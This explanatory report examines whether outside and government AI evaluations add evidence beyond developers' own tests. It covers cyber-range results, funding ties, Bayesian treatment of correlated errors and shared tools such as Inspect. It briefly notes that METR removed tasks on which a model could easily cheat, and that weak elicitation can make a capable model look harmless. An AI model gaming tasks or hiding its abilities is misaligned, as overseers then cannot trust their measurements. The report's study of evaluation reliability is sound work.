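# Do third-party and government AI evaluations provide evidence independent of developers' own?

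## Who tests AI models besides their developers

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The company that builds a model normally runs these tests before release and reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its abilities, its risks and the tests behind those claims. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that policymakers and ordinary users mostly rely on such published results rather than running their own tests.

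Nonprofits, security companies, government institutes, and university researchers with access only to the public product also test developers' models. In this report, a developer evaluation is a test that the developer runs and reports, and an outside evaluation is a test or review by anyone else.

### From a question to a published result

Testing whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, involves seven stages: choosing the question, choosing the tasks, choosing the model checkpoint, eliciting the model's capabilities, scoring the results, interpreting them and publishing them. A choice at any stage can make the model appear more or less capable.

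An evaluator must first define the question, because "break into a network" is too vague to test. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, uses a demanding definition, rating a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model, with no human help, can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, asked the narrower question of whether a model can find its own way into one company network, Zero Energy. The network had been through a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in.

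Evaluators can test a model by giving it tasks in a cyber range, a simulated network of machines and services. Zero Energy is one such range. An older range from the AI Security Institute, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines. The institute thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

The tester also needs a particular version of the model. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, whose abilities differ. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for an earlier checkpoint. Luck could explain that difference, since each checkpoint had only ten attempts. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to solve a simulated industrial control system, succeeding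 in three of ten attempts.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The main elicitation tool for network attacks is an agent harness, software that lets the model run commands, read the results and continue through many steps. A bad harness or a small budget can make a capable model look harmless, so the institute attaches a budget to its estimates. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an institute estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, given a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

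Scoring converts the record of the attempts into a number. When the AI Security Institute ran the earlier Mythos checkpoint on "The Last Ones", the model achieved a complete takeover in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Counting only complete takeovers suggests that the model usually fails, even though the average number of steps suggests that it usually gets most of the way.

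Test results also need interpretation. GPT-6.2 Astra got into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes for an estimated $50 of computing. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) lists reasons for caution: nobody was defending the network, the model's cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it a head start. On that reading, the result shows a big jump in ability but does not show that a customer could use the public product to break into a real company. Based on the same 12 runs, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The two readings are compatible because the first concerns today's product and the second concerns what attackers may soon have.

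The last stage is publication, when someone decides which results to release, when, and in how much detail. A reader who sees only the final score cannot check the earlier choices. *Audit Cards (2025)* proposes that every evaluation report cover six things: who the auditor is, the scope, the method, the resources the auditor could use, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

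### Who starts the test and who pays

In a developer evaluation, the developer starts the test, pays for it and controls all seven stages.

A developer can also bring in a contractor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls this "supplementation". Outside specialists design tests in fields such as biosecurity, or help when the developer's own team has too much work. Here too the developer starts the work and pays for it, and the specialists are there more to extend its testing than to check its claims.

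A nonprofit invited by the developer comes closer to a check. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks by themselves, labels most of its published model evaluations "Partnership". METR uses its own methods but works at the company's invitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes OpenAI's commitment to work with third parties if OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". The reviewers gave OpenAI's framework 25% for outside replication of its tests. The law has begun to remove some of this discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI (2026)* notes that Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year, though the audit covers compliance with the statute and need not include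 new tests of any model.

Developers may offer to pay the evaluators they invite, including nonprofits. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline, and METR has its own rules about taking developers' money. The sample contracts published with the post call the assessor "Supplier", so on paper an invited evaluator can look much like a contractor. Commercial testers also work by arrangement with developers. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on three sets of hacking tests, which led to its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

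Government testing bodies are publicly funded. The AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The legal powers and status of these bodies vary by country. They can choose their own questions, but a test like the one on Zero Energy requires a model with its safeguards switched off, which is not available to the public, so in practice they need the developer's cooperation.

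Finally, some outsiders test models using only the access any customer has. They initiate the tests themselves and find their own funding, often from universities or charities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. They consider such work valuable but insufficient, because public material rarely reveals the exact conditions of a developer's tests or whether the company withheld bad results. The same organisation can be an invited tester for some evaluations and an outsider for others. METR, for example, marks its June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement".

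Some outside bodies review a developer's evidence and argument without running the model themselves. In one large experiment, OpenAI further trained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few other organisations had the equipment to repeat the work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method and results. This kind of review differs from a re-measurement, which produces new data on the model. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that well-known papers on AI auditing conflate the two, although they probably require very different skills. The distinction matters for confirming a developer's results, because a reviewer can catch a bad inference but starts from the numbers the developer supplied.

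Who controls an evaluation is a separate question from who starts it and who pays for it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, model access and money the test needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects it examines, evaluators who had authority over design but not over these resources never achieved more than partial independence. Government institutes divide the work similarly. In three joint exercises by an international network of these institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ever ran a model.

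### How much of the testing comes from outside

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), provides the most direct count. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models and traces each one to the body that ran it and to that body's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% (about 353) were internal. That leaves about 166 for everyone else, a little over two per system card.

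Some of those 166 come from the same outside bodies, which recur in the cards of different developers. In some cases, a developer funds a body that helps evaluate its models. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports the evaluators. Some overlap would occur by chance in any small field, but the researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be under chance allocation.

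*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support (2026)* lists the research group's principal supporters, including the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund, which the developers' own Frontier Model Forum supports. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, reported that British and American government institutes had used test sets it had funded when they examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Evaluators also work for one another. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU AI Office, and one with METR to build a software engineering benchmark.

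The researchers describe their mapping as preliminary and state that the visible network contains only what evaluators and funders disclose. Another reason not to read 68% as the developers' share of all testing is that developers write the system cards. A card will usually omit tests that a university group runs uninvited after the model's release, as well as any internal tests the company preferred to leave out. The figure best describes the evidence that developers publish on release day.

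The balance is nearly the reverse for social impacts. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models against 248 sources published after release. Of the later sources, 211 were entirely third-party, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 came from developers who had tested both their own models and other companies'. The team scored each report from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test and put it in context) on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators.

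Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64. The gap held for all seven subjects in a statistical model that accounted for differences between providers, countries and regions. The estimated odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times lower for a developer's report. Developers' coverage of bias and environmental cost had also declined over time. In ten interviews, people who build models gave some of the reasons. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

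The measured gap is probably larger than the real one. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so every paper in the sample contained one, while a developer's report that skipped the subject scored zero. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, not whether the test is sound, which the team say they did not assess. They left out the cooperative reports by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, which deal with other risks such as biosecurity, so we can conclude little from their result about tests for dangerous abilities.

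How much outsiders can learn without a developer's help depends on what they are examining. Anyone with access to a chatbot can check it for bias, but outsiders can't find out how much the company paid its data labellers, and only 8% of developers' reports mentioned such labour at all. Tests for dangerous abilities fall between these cases, because an outsider can use the public product to try to hack a simulated network but needs the developer's help to try it with the safeguards off.

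That help is one reason why a second opinion may be worth less than it seems. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Irregular found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The AI Security Institute found that the model could get through Zero Energy. All three results point to strong hacking ability. The second and third add a great deal to the first if the tests could have gone wrong only for unrelated reasons, but much less if a single fault could have affected all three.

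## When a second test result adds evidence

Suppose a developer tests a new model for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into company networks unaided, and finds no sign of it. An outside evaluator then runs its own test and gets the same result. How much evidence the second result adds depends on how often each test misses the ability and whether the two tests tend to miss it in the same models.

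### One clean result

Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the model lacks the capability. If the model lacks it, the developer's test always gives a clean result. If the model has it, the test misses it 30% of the time. Real tests do raise false alarms, but leaving them out keeps the arithmetic short.

Of 1,600 hypothetical models, 800 have the capability and 800 are harmless because they lack it. All 800 harmless models and 240 (30%) of the capable ones pass the test. Of the 1,040 models that pass, 800 are harmless, so one clean result raises the probability that a model is harmless from 0.5 to 800/1,040, or 0.769.

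The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times as probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A clean result has probability 1 if the model lacks the capability and 0.3 if the model has it, so its likelihood ratio is 1/0.3, or 3.33. Multiplying the reader's starting odds of 1 to 1 by 3.33 gives odds of 3.33 to 1 that the model lacks the capability, which is again a probability of 0.769.

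### Two clean results

Now suppose an outside evaluator tests the same model with an equally good test, which also misses the capability 30% of the time. If its misses are independent of the developer's, it will miss 30% of the 240 capable models that passed the developer's test, which leaves 72. The 800 harmless models also pass both tests, so the share of passing models that are harmless is 800/872, or 91.7%.

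That calculation assumes conditional independence, which means that someone who already knows whether the model has the capability learns nothing about one result from seeing the other. Conditionally independent results can still agree often. In the example, a clean result from the developer raises the chance of a clean result from the outsider from 65% to 84%, because it makes it more likely that the model lacks the capability. The assumption fails if the results are still correlated among models that all have the capability.

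Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, write the condition as a pair of equations. If H is the hypothesis and E1 and E2 are the results, then

P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)

and the same must hold with "not H" in place of H. When both equations hold, the likelihood ratios multiply. Two clean results then have a ratio of 3.33 × 3.33, or 11.1. Stegenga and Menon prove that two such results, each of which supports a hypothesis, always support it more strongly together than either does alone. They also think people expect too much of agreement. The proof guarantees some gain in probability, which can be small, and experimenters typically don't know enough about how their errors are related to tell whether the equations hold.

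### A fault that both tests share

Suppose both testers use an agent harness that sometimes stops the model before it can finish the attack. This is a shared failure cause, a single fault that makes both evaluations err in the same direction. If it affects 20% of the capable models, both tests miss those 160 models.

To keep the comparison fair, each test should still miss 30% of the 800 capable models, or 240. The shared fault accounts for 160 of these, so each test must independently miss another 80 of the remaining 640, or 12.5%. The outsider's test therefore also misses 12.5% of the 80 that the developer's test misses, which is 10. So 170 capable models pass both tests, or 0.2125 of the 800, compared with 0.09 when all the errors were independent. The reader's probability that a model passing both tests lacks the capability is now 800/970, or 0.825.

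The outside result therefore raises the reader's probability from 0.769 to 0.825, whereas an independent result would have raised it to 0.917. Given that the developer's test was already clean, the outside result's likelihood ratio has fallen from 3.33 to 1.41. The outside test is still as accurate as before, so checking each tester's miss rate separately would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to compare which models the two tests miss, and that requires models already known to have the capability.

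Adding testers who use the same harness hardly raises the probability. A third tester brings it to 0.832. The 160 models affected by the shared fault pass every test no matter how many testers join, so the probability cannot exceed 800/960, or about 0.833.

Legal philosophy has a close parallel. In the classic mathematical model of a jury, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches certainty as the jury grows, if jurors are better than chance and err independently. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) objects that real jurors learn about the facts only through a shared body of evidence, so adding jurors won't correct the error if that evidence is misleading.

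### A weaker test with its own faults

An outsider with poor access to the model misses the capability 60% of the time, twice as often as the well-equipped outsider, but its misses are unrelated to the developer's. It therefore misses 144 of the 240 capable models that passed the developer's test. After two clean results, the probability that a model lacks the capability is 800/944, or 0.847, slightly higher than the 0.825 from the well-equipped outsider with the shared harness.

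| Evidence | Capable models that still pass (of 800) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean result | 240 | 3.33 | 0.769 |
| Two clean results, independent errors | 72 | 11.1 | 0.917 |
| Two clean results, shared fault in 20% of cases | 170 | 4.71 | 0.825 |
| Any number of clean results, same shared fault | more than 160 | below 5 | below 0.833 |
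| Developer's result plus a poorly equipped independent outsider | 144 | 5.56 | 0.847 |

On its own, the poorly equipped test is by far the worse of the two, since a single clean result from it would raise the reader's confidence only from 0.5 to 0.625. It is useful because it can catch what the developer's test misses. Similarly, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a model by the psychologist Robin Hogarth in which the best expert to add to a group is often one who lowers the average correlation between its members, rather than the one with the best individual record.

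The advantage is narrow and depends on the numbers chosen. If the shared fault were present for only 10% of capable models, the well-equipped outsider's result would bring the reader's probability to 0.874 and be much the stronger evidence. The two outsiders' results are equally strong when the fault is present for about 15.5%. The example also assumes that poor access causes only faults that the developer's test doesn't share. Poor access is therefore not an advantage in itself, and an outsider with good access and its own methods would provide stronger evidence than either.

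### Separate organisations and separate errors

The calculation depends on whether the testers' errors have a common cause, so it would be the same if both testers worked for one company. Working for separate organisations is neither necessary nor sufficient to rule out a common cause.

In 2011 the physics experiment OPERA measured particles called neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. A second team, ICARUS, then made its own measurement. Claveau (2013) points out in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the teams used different detectors but the same neutrino beams from CERN, the European physics laboratory. ICARUS could therefore expose a defect in OPERA's detector, and such a defect became the official explanation of the anomaly. A fault in the beam might have misled both teams.

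Results from different instruments can also share an error. During the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and other laboratories purified it and studied its function. Most scientists later concluded that mesosomes were artefacts. Stegenga and Menon trace the early agreement to a shared technique for preparing the samples, a problem that changing microscopes could not correct.

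Test results that agree can be weaker evidence if they share a step, even when their conclusion is true. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that genes are made of DNA, including chemical composition, molecular weight and the effects of different enzymes. Critics replied that all six relied on the same purified substance, which could have contained up to 5% protein that the chemical tests would miss. The hypothesis was right, but the six results were weaker evidence than six independent results would have been.

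Two results can also each support a hypothesis while their combination counts against it. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from the town of La Jolla. The killer left a blond hair and type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each trait, so each clue alone makes it more likely that the killer is from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. Together, the clues lower the probability that the killer is from La Jolla to one third. The dependence comes from the population of suspects, since the laboratory methods for hair and blood share nothing important.

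A second test can add evidence even when the same organization runs both. Suppose a developer has two internal teams. One prompts the model to attack a network, and the other first trains the model further on hacking problems. A capable model might fail the prompted test because the prompts were bad, and the training would probably get around that. The two tests could then fail for largely different reasons. They can also share an assumption that is very unlikely to be wrong. Stegenga and Menon note that two kinds of microscope may both rely on wave optics without harm, because the theory is so well established that it is not a realistic source of error.

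Some direct measurements of shared errors come from AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Researchers can give several judges the same questions, compare their verdicts with trusted answers, and calculate how strongly their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0 means the errors have no linear association, and 1 means the judges err on exactly the same items.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked six leading models which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42 on average) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download, was 0.07.

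Company boundaries mattered more in another experiment. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, used 21 judge configurations and found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Judges are only an analogy for evaluation organisations, whose staff and methods differ in other ways, though separate teams of people also make errors that coincide. The two experiments show that models from different companies don't reliably make different errors.

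### Counting effective sources

Many evaluations produce a score, such as the percentage of tasks solved, which a reader may want to average across several testers. Averaging helps because, if n testers have independent errors with the same variance (the mean squared error, if the errors centre on zero), their average error has 1/n of that variance.

Correlated errors cancel less. Call the variance of each tester's error v and the correlation between any two errors r. The variance of the average is then

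(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

An average of m independent scores would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0, the effective number is n. If r is 0.5, two testers count as 1.33 independent ones and ten count as 1.82. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so testers with an error correlation of 0.5 never count as more than two independent ones, however many there are. The statistician Leslie Kish set out the formula in 1965 for survey sampling. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, later showed that a set of dependent information sources is also equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

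Correlated errors can remove most of the evidence that extra AI judges would otherwise add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors on 1,000 items was 0.391, so the nine judges provided as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones. The first five alone provided as much as 1.96, and adding more judges with equally correlated errors could never raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

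Hard questions could make even otherwise dissimilar judges fail together. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items according to how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges. The "right" answer was the annotators' majority view, so some shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the effective number was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

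The same formula gives 2.6 effective votes for the 21 configurations in *SynthAVE*. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as a panel of three and found an error correlation of 0.56, which makes the panel equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. The three models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their few errors fell largely on the same items.

Hossain and colleagues also found that diversity can compensate for lower accuracy only up to a point, as in the example of the poorly equipped outsider. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to the six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, but the panel of three strong judges reached 93.3%.

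The formula requires the correlation between errors, not the correlation between scores. Broomell and Budescu collect studies in which experts' judgments correlated at 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. They attribute such correlations partly to shared data, training and tools. But some of the agreement must come from experts correctly following the same facts, and that part doesn't weaken the evidence.

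The formula also works better for averages than for yes-or-no tests. In the shared-harness example, the correlation between misses is 0.58, so the formula would put the ceiling at 1.7 independent tests. The true ceiling is a likelihood ratio of 5, which is equivalent to the evidence from 1.34 independent tests.

### When a test finds something

A shared fault like the one in the example can make a model look less capable than it is, but not more capable. If the outside evaluator sees the model break into the network, the reader should conclude that the model can do it, even if the evaluator borrowed all its software from the developer and the developer's own test found no such ability.

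Dependence makes an outside tester less likely to find a capability the developer missed. Of the 240 capable models the developer misses, an equally good independent tester would catch 168, a poorly equipped independent tester 96, and an outside tester with the shared harness 70. But such a discovery is equally conclusive whichever tester makes it.

This remains roughly true when tests can raise false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly reports the capability in 1% of harmless models and correctly reports it in 70% of capable ones. A detection has a likelihood ratio of 70 in favour of the capability, which raises an undecided reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.986. A clean result has a ratio of only about 3.3 against it. This asymmetry comes from the low false alarm rate, so a detection deserves this much weight only if that rate really is low.

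Evaluators can often check this directly. A successful attack leaves a log and sometimes a working program that others can examine or run again. Evaluators can't check a failure in the same way, because it may reflect the model's limits or the tester's. Reading the log can also reveal that a detection means less than it seemed to, as with the setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy. If two testers use the same scoring program and it counts failed attacks as successes, both will report false detections. The second detection then adds little evidence, and someone has to read the logs to see whether the attacks worked.

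Correlated errors also make agreement between two testers weaker evidence that their scores are accurate, but they make a large gap between the scores harder to attribute to error. Suppose each tester has a typical error of 5 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of their scores has a typical error of 3.5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the figure found for the three leading judges, the average has a typical error of 4.4 points. The typical gap due to error, however, falls from 7.1 points to 4.7, because shared errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A 10-point gap would be fairly ordinary for independent testers, but more than twice the typical size for testers with this correlation.

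When closely related testers get very different scores, there is therefore good reason to check whether they did something different, such as testing another checkpoint or using a larger computing budget. The gap alone does not show whose result is right. For a dangerous capability, the higher score usually deserves the closer look, because weak elicitation can easily make a capable model look harmless. Published results that report no problem have a further weakness, because conflicting results may have gone unpublished.

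### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

The preference for independent testers is an instance of what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, state it as the claim that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Two positive results from separate instruments should then count for more than two from the same one, other things being equal.

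The same two philosophers found exceptions. In their model, presented in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) and a book published the following year, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random answers whatever the truth. Two matching answers from one instrument provide evidence about the hypothesis and also suggest that the instrument is reliable, because a random one would often have contradicted itself.

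Repeating the same test can provide more evidence than running a separate one. Suppose an undecided reader gives a test only a 20% chance of working, and a useless test returns "clean" 20% of the time. One clean result raises the probability that the model lacks the capability from 0.5 to 0.692. A second clean result raises it to 0.835 if it comes from a separate test of the same kind, and to 0.879 if it comes from the original test. A useless test would be unlikely to return "clean" twice in a row, so the repeated result makes the reader much more confident in the original test.

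Two positive results from a single instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments when the chance that an instrument is useless, multiplied by the chance that a useless instrument gives a negative answer, exceeds one half. This exception can arise only if the reader thinks the instrument is more likely useless than reliable. In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

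Claveau objects that unreliable methods in science seldom behave like coin tosses. His example is a statistical correlation computed twice from the same data. If an unmeasured cause distorts the correlation, it distorts both calculations equally, so the second answer matches the first. He therefore replaces the random instrument with a biased one that always gives the same answer. With the numbers above, a second clean result from the original test then leaves the reader at 0.692, the same as after the first, while a clean result from a separate test still brings the reader to 0.835. In this model, two fully independent sources always provide stronger evidence than a single source used twice.

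Claveau then found exceptions of his own between these extremes, where two sources share some of their potential faults. In his model, a little more independence can weaken the confirmation, but only if the reader's trust in each source is below about 0.18. If biased sources usually give positive answers, a second positive answer can even lower the probability of the hypothesis, because the reader trusts the sources so little that they take the match as a sign that both are biased.

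These exceptions may come from the way Claveau measures partial independence. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, shows that the measure sometimes produces impossible negative probabilities. When he replaces it with a measure that is linear between full dependence and full independence, Claveau's exceptions disappear. Some of them did not involve negative probabilities, so the result shows that the exceptions depend on a debatable choice of measure more than it refutes them. The exceptions Bovens and Hartmann found remain under the linear measure.

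Another exception concerns partly biased sources, such as a drug trial that leans towards its sponsor's product. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, find that with such sources, repeating one study can confirm a hypothesis more than running a separate one. This happens when a positive result from a biased study has a higher likelihood ratio than one from an unbiased study, which is possible if the biased study is much better at detecting a real effect. We would normally expect bias to make a study less informative, in which case the separate study confirms more.

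Tests of AI models contain both randomness and fixed bias. A model may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so repeating the test with the same harness gives a better estimate of how often it succeeds under those conditions. But a harness that stops the model too early will do so on every attempt. Bovens and Hartmann's model applies to the randomness, and Claveau's applies to the fixed bias. Once a tester has run enough attempts to average out the randomness, further clean results with the same harness add almost no evidence, whether the developer or someone else runs the tests.

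## Shared tasks, software and contractors

A developer and an outside evaluator can in effect run the same test. They may use identical tasks, take tasks from the same contractor, run them with the same software, or mark the answers by the same rules. The errors they have in common depend on which of these they share.

| What both testers use | Errors they share | Errors that stay separate |
|---|---|---|
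| The same tasks | Wrong answer keys, unclear questions, tasks that miss the real skill, answers that leaked into training data | Misreporting, arithmetic, choice of checkpoint, computing budget |
| Different tasks from one contractor | The contractor's view of which skills matter, gaps in its experts' knowledge | Mistakes in single questions, misreporting, choice of checkpoint |
| The same testing software | Bugs, default prompts, limits that stop a model too early | Faults in the tasks, misreporting, choice of checkpoint |
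| The same scoring rules or AI grader | Right answers marked wrong, wrong answers marked right | Weak elicitation, misreporting, choice of checkpoint |

Suppose a test has 100 problems and the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. A model that solves every problem will score 80 no matter who runs the test, so two testers can get the same wrong score. A second run can still reveal that the first tester miscalculated the score, tested a stronger checkpoint than the one released, or published a score it never obtained.

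### SecureBio's virology test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers the practical knowledge a virologist needs when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio says the full test has 322 questions, some with images, and leaves out openly hazardous material.

Developers run the VCT themselves. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) both have sections on it. SecureBio also runs it as an outside evaluator. In April 2026 it measured a score of 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol running outside Codex, OpenAI's agent harness.

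If a developer's VCT score matched SecureBio's score for the same model, a reader could be fairly sure that the developer had run the test properly and reported the result honestly. But both scores would be based on the same questions, and a model that answers questions about laboratory work well may not be able to help someone do that work.

The human scores used for comparison are shared too. SecureBio gives expert biologists questions from their own fields and compares models' scores with theirs. On its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), the median expert scored below 31%, and the Beam report uses 31% as its benchmark for human expertise. If SecureBio's experts were rushed or unusually weak, every developer that cites the figure will overstate its model's performance relative to experts by the same amount.

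Two scores reported under the same test name may also come from different questions. The Beam report counts 279 questions in the full VCT, while SecureBio counts 322. Beam's developers left out the 172 that need images, so their result comes from 107 questions. On the HPCT, they report that Beam scored 61% and ranked first among 13 models, although SecureBio had measured 64.7% for GPT-5.5 seven months earlier. Beam's first place must depend on which models its developers included and how they ran them.

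SecureBio has influenced more than one task set. It based both the HPCT and a third test, which covers molecular biology, on the VCT, so a model that does well on all three has done well on only one test design. SecureBio also helps write tests that developers run in-house. According to the reference page *SecureBio*, its contributions to Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview included long virology tasks, written with the firms Deloitte and Signature Science, and a task on designing DNA that evades screening by gene synthesis companies. SecureBio's own assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also included a screening-evasion task. If SecureBio's experts overlooked a route to misuse, it could therefore be missing from both Anthropic's internal tests and the outside tests of OpenAI's models.

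Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish writing an evaluation from running one in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, though they note that the boundary can blur. An outside organization that runs its own test on one company's model and writes tests for another does both. This is probably common, since *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found the same few outside organizations in different developers' system cards.

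Cyber tests are similarly mixed. xAI's card covers CyberGym and CVE-Bench, two public sets of hacking tasks that anyone can rerun, while Irregular worked with OpenAI on its tests of GPT-6 Astra. If a system card repeats results that Irregular has also published, both documents report the same measurement.

It is often unclear who paid for such work. Of the 20 evaluation reports that *Audit Cards* examined, only three gave any information about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and all three came from developers. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute gave none.

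### METR's software tasks and Inspect

METR measures models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It built the tasks itself and runs them on models from several developers. In a January revision, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. It also changed the definitions of 40 existing tasks and dropped 15, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat. Roughly a third of the original tasks had needed repair or removal, and any other evaluator who ran them would have been affected by the same faults.

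The new set has 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, but METR has timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are wrong, a second tester who used them would get a time horizon that is off in the same direction as METR's.

At the same time, METR switched from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the AI Security Institute made public in May 2024. Inspect gives tasks to a model, lets it use tools, keeps logs and scores the results. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* lists METR, Apollo Research and other governments' institutes among Inspect's users. SecureBio uses Inspect's standard agent for some of its biology tasks, and Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, on Inspect. The institute's list of Inspect extensions also includes Petri,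 Anthropic's tool for testing how models behave. A serious bug in Inspect could therefore affect government, nonprofit and developer results at once.

METR's move between two evaluation systems, Vivaria and Inspect, shows how much the software can affect a model's measured performance. METR ran the same tasks on both systems with five models. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 on Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon on Inspect, 164 minutes compared with 122, but the difference was not significant. When METR ran three models on the new task set, the two systems gave nearly identical results, with o3's horizon at 116 minutes on one and 119 on the other.

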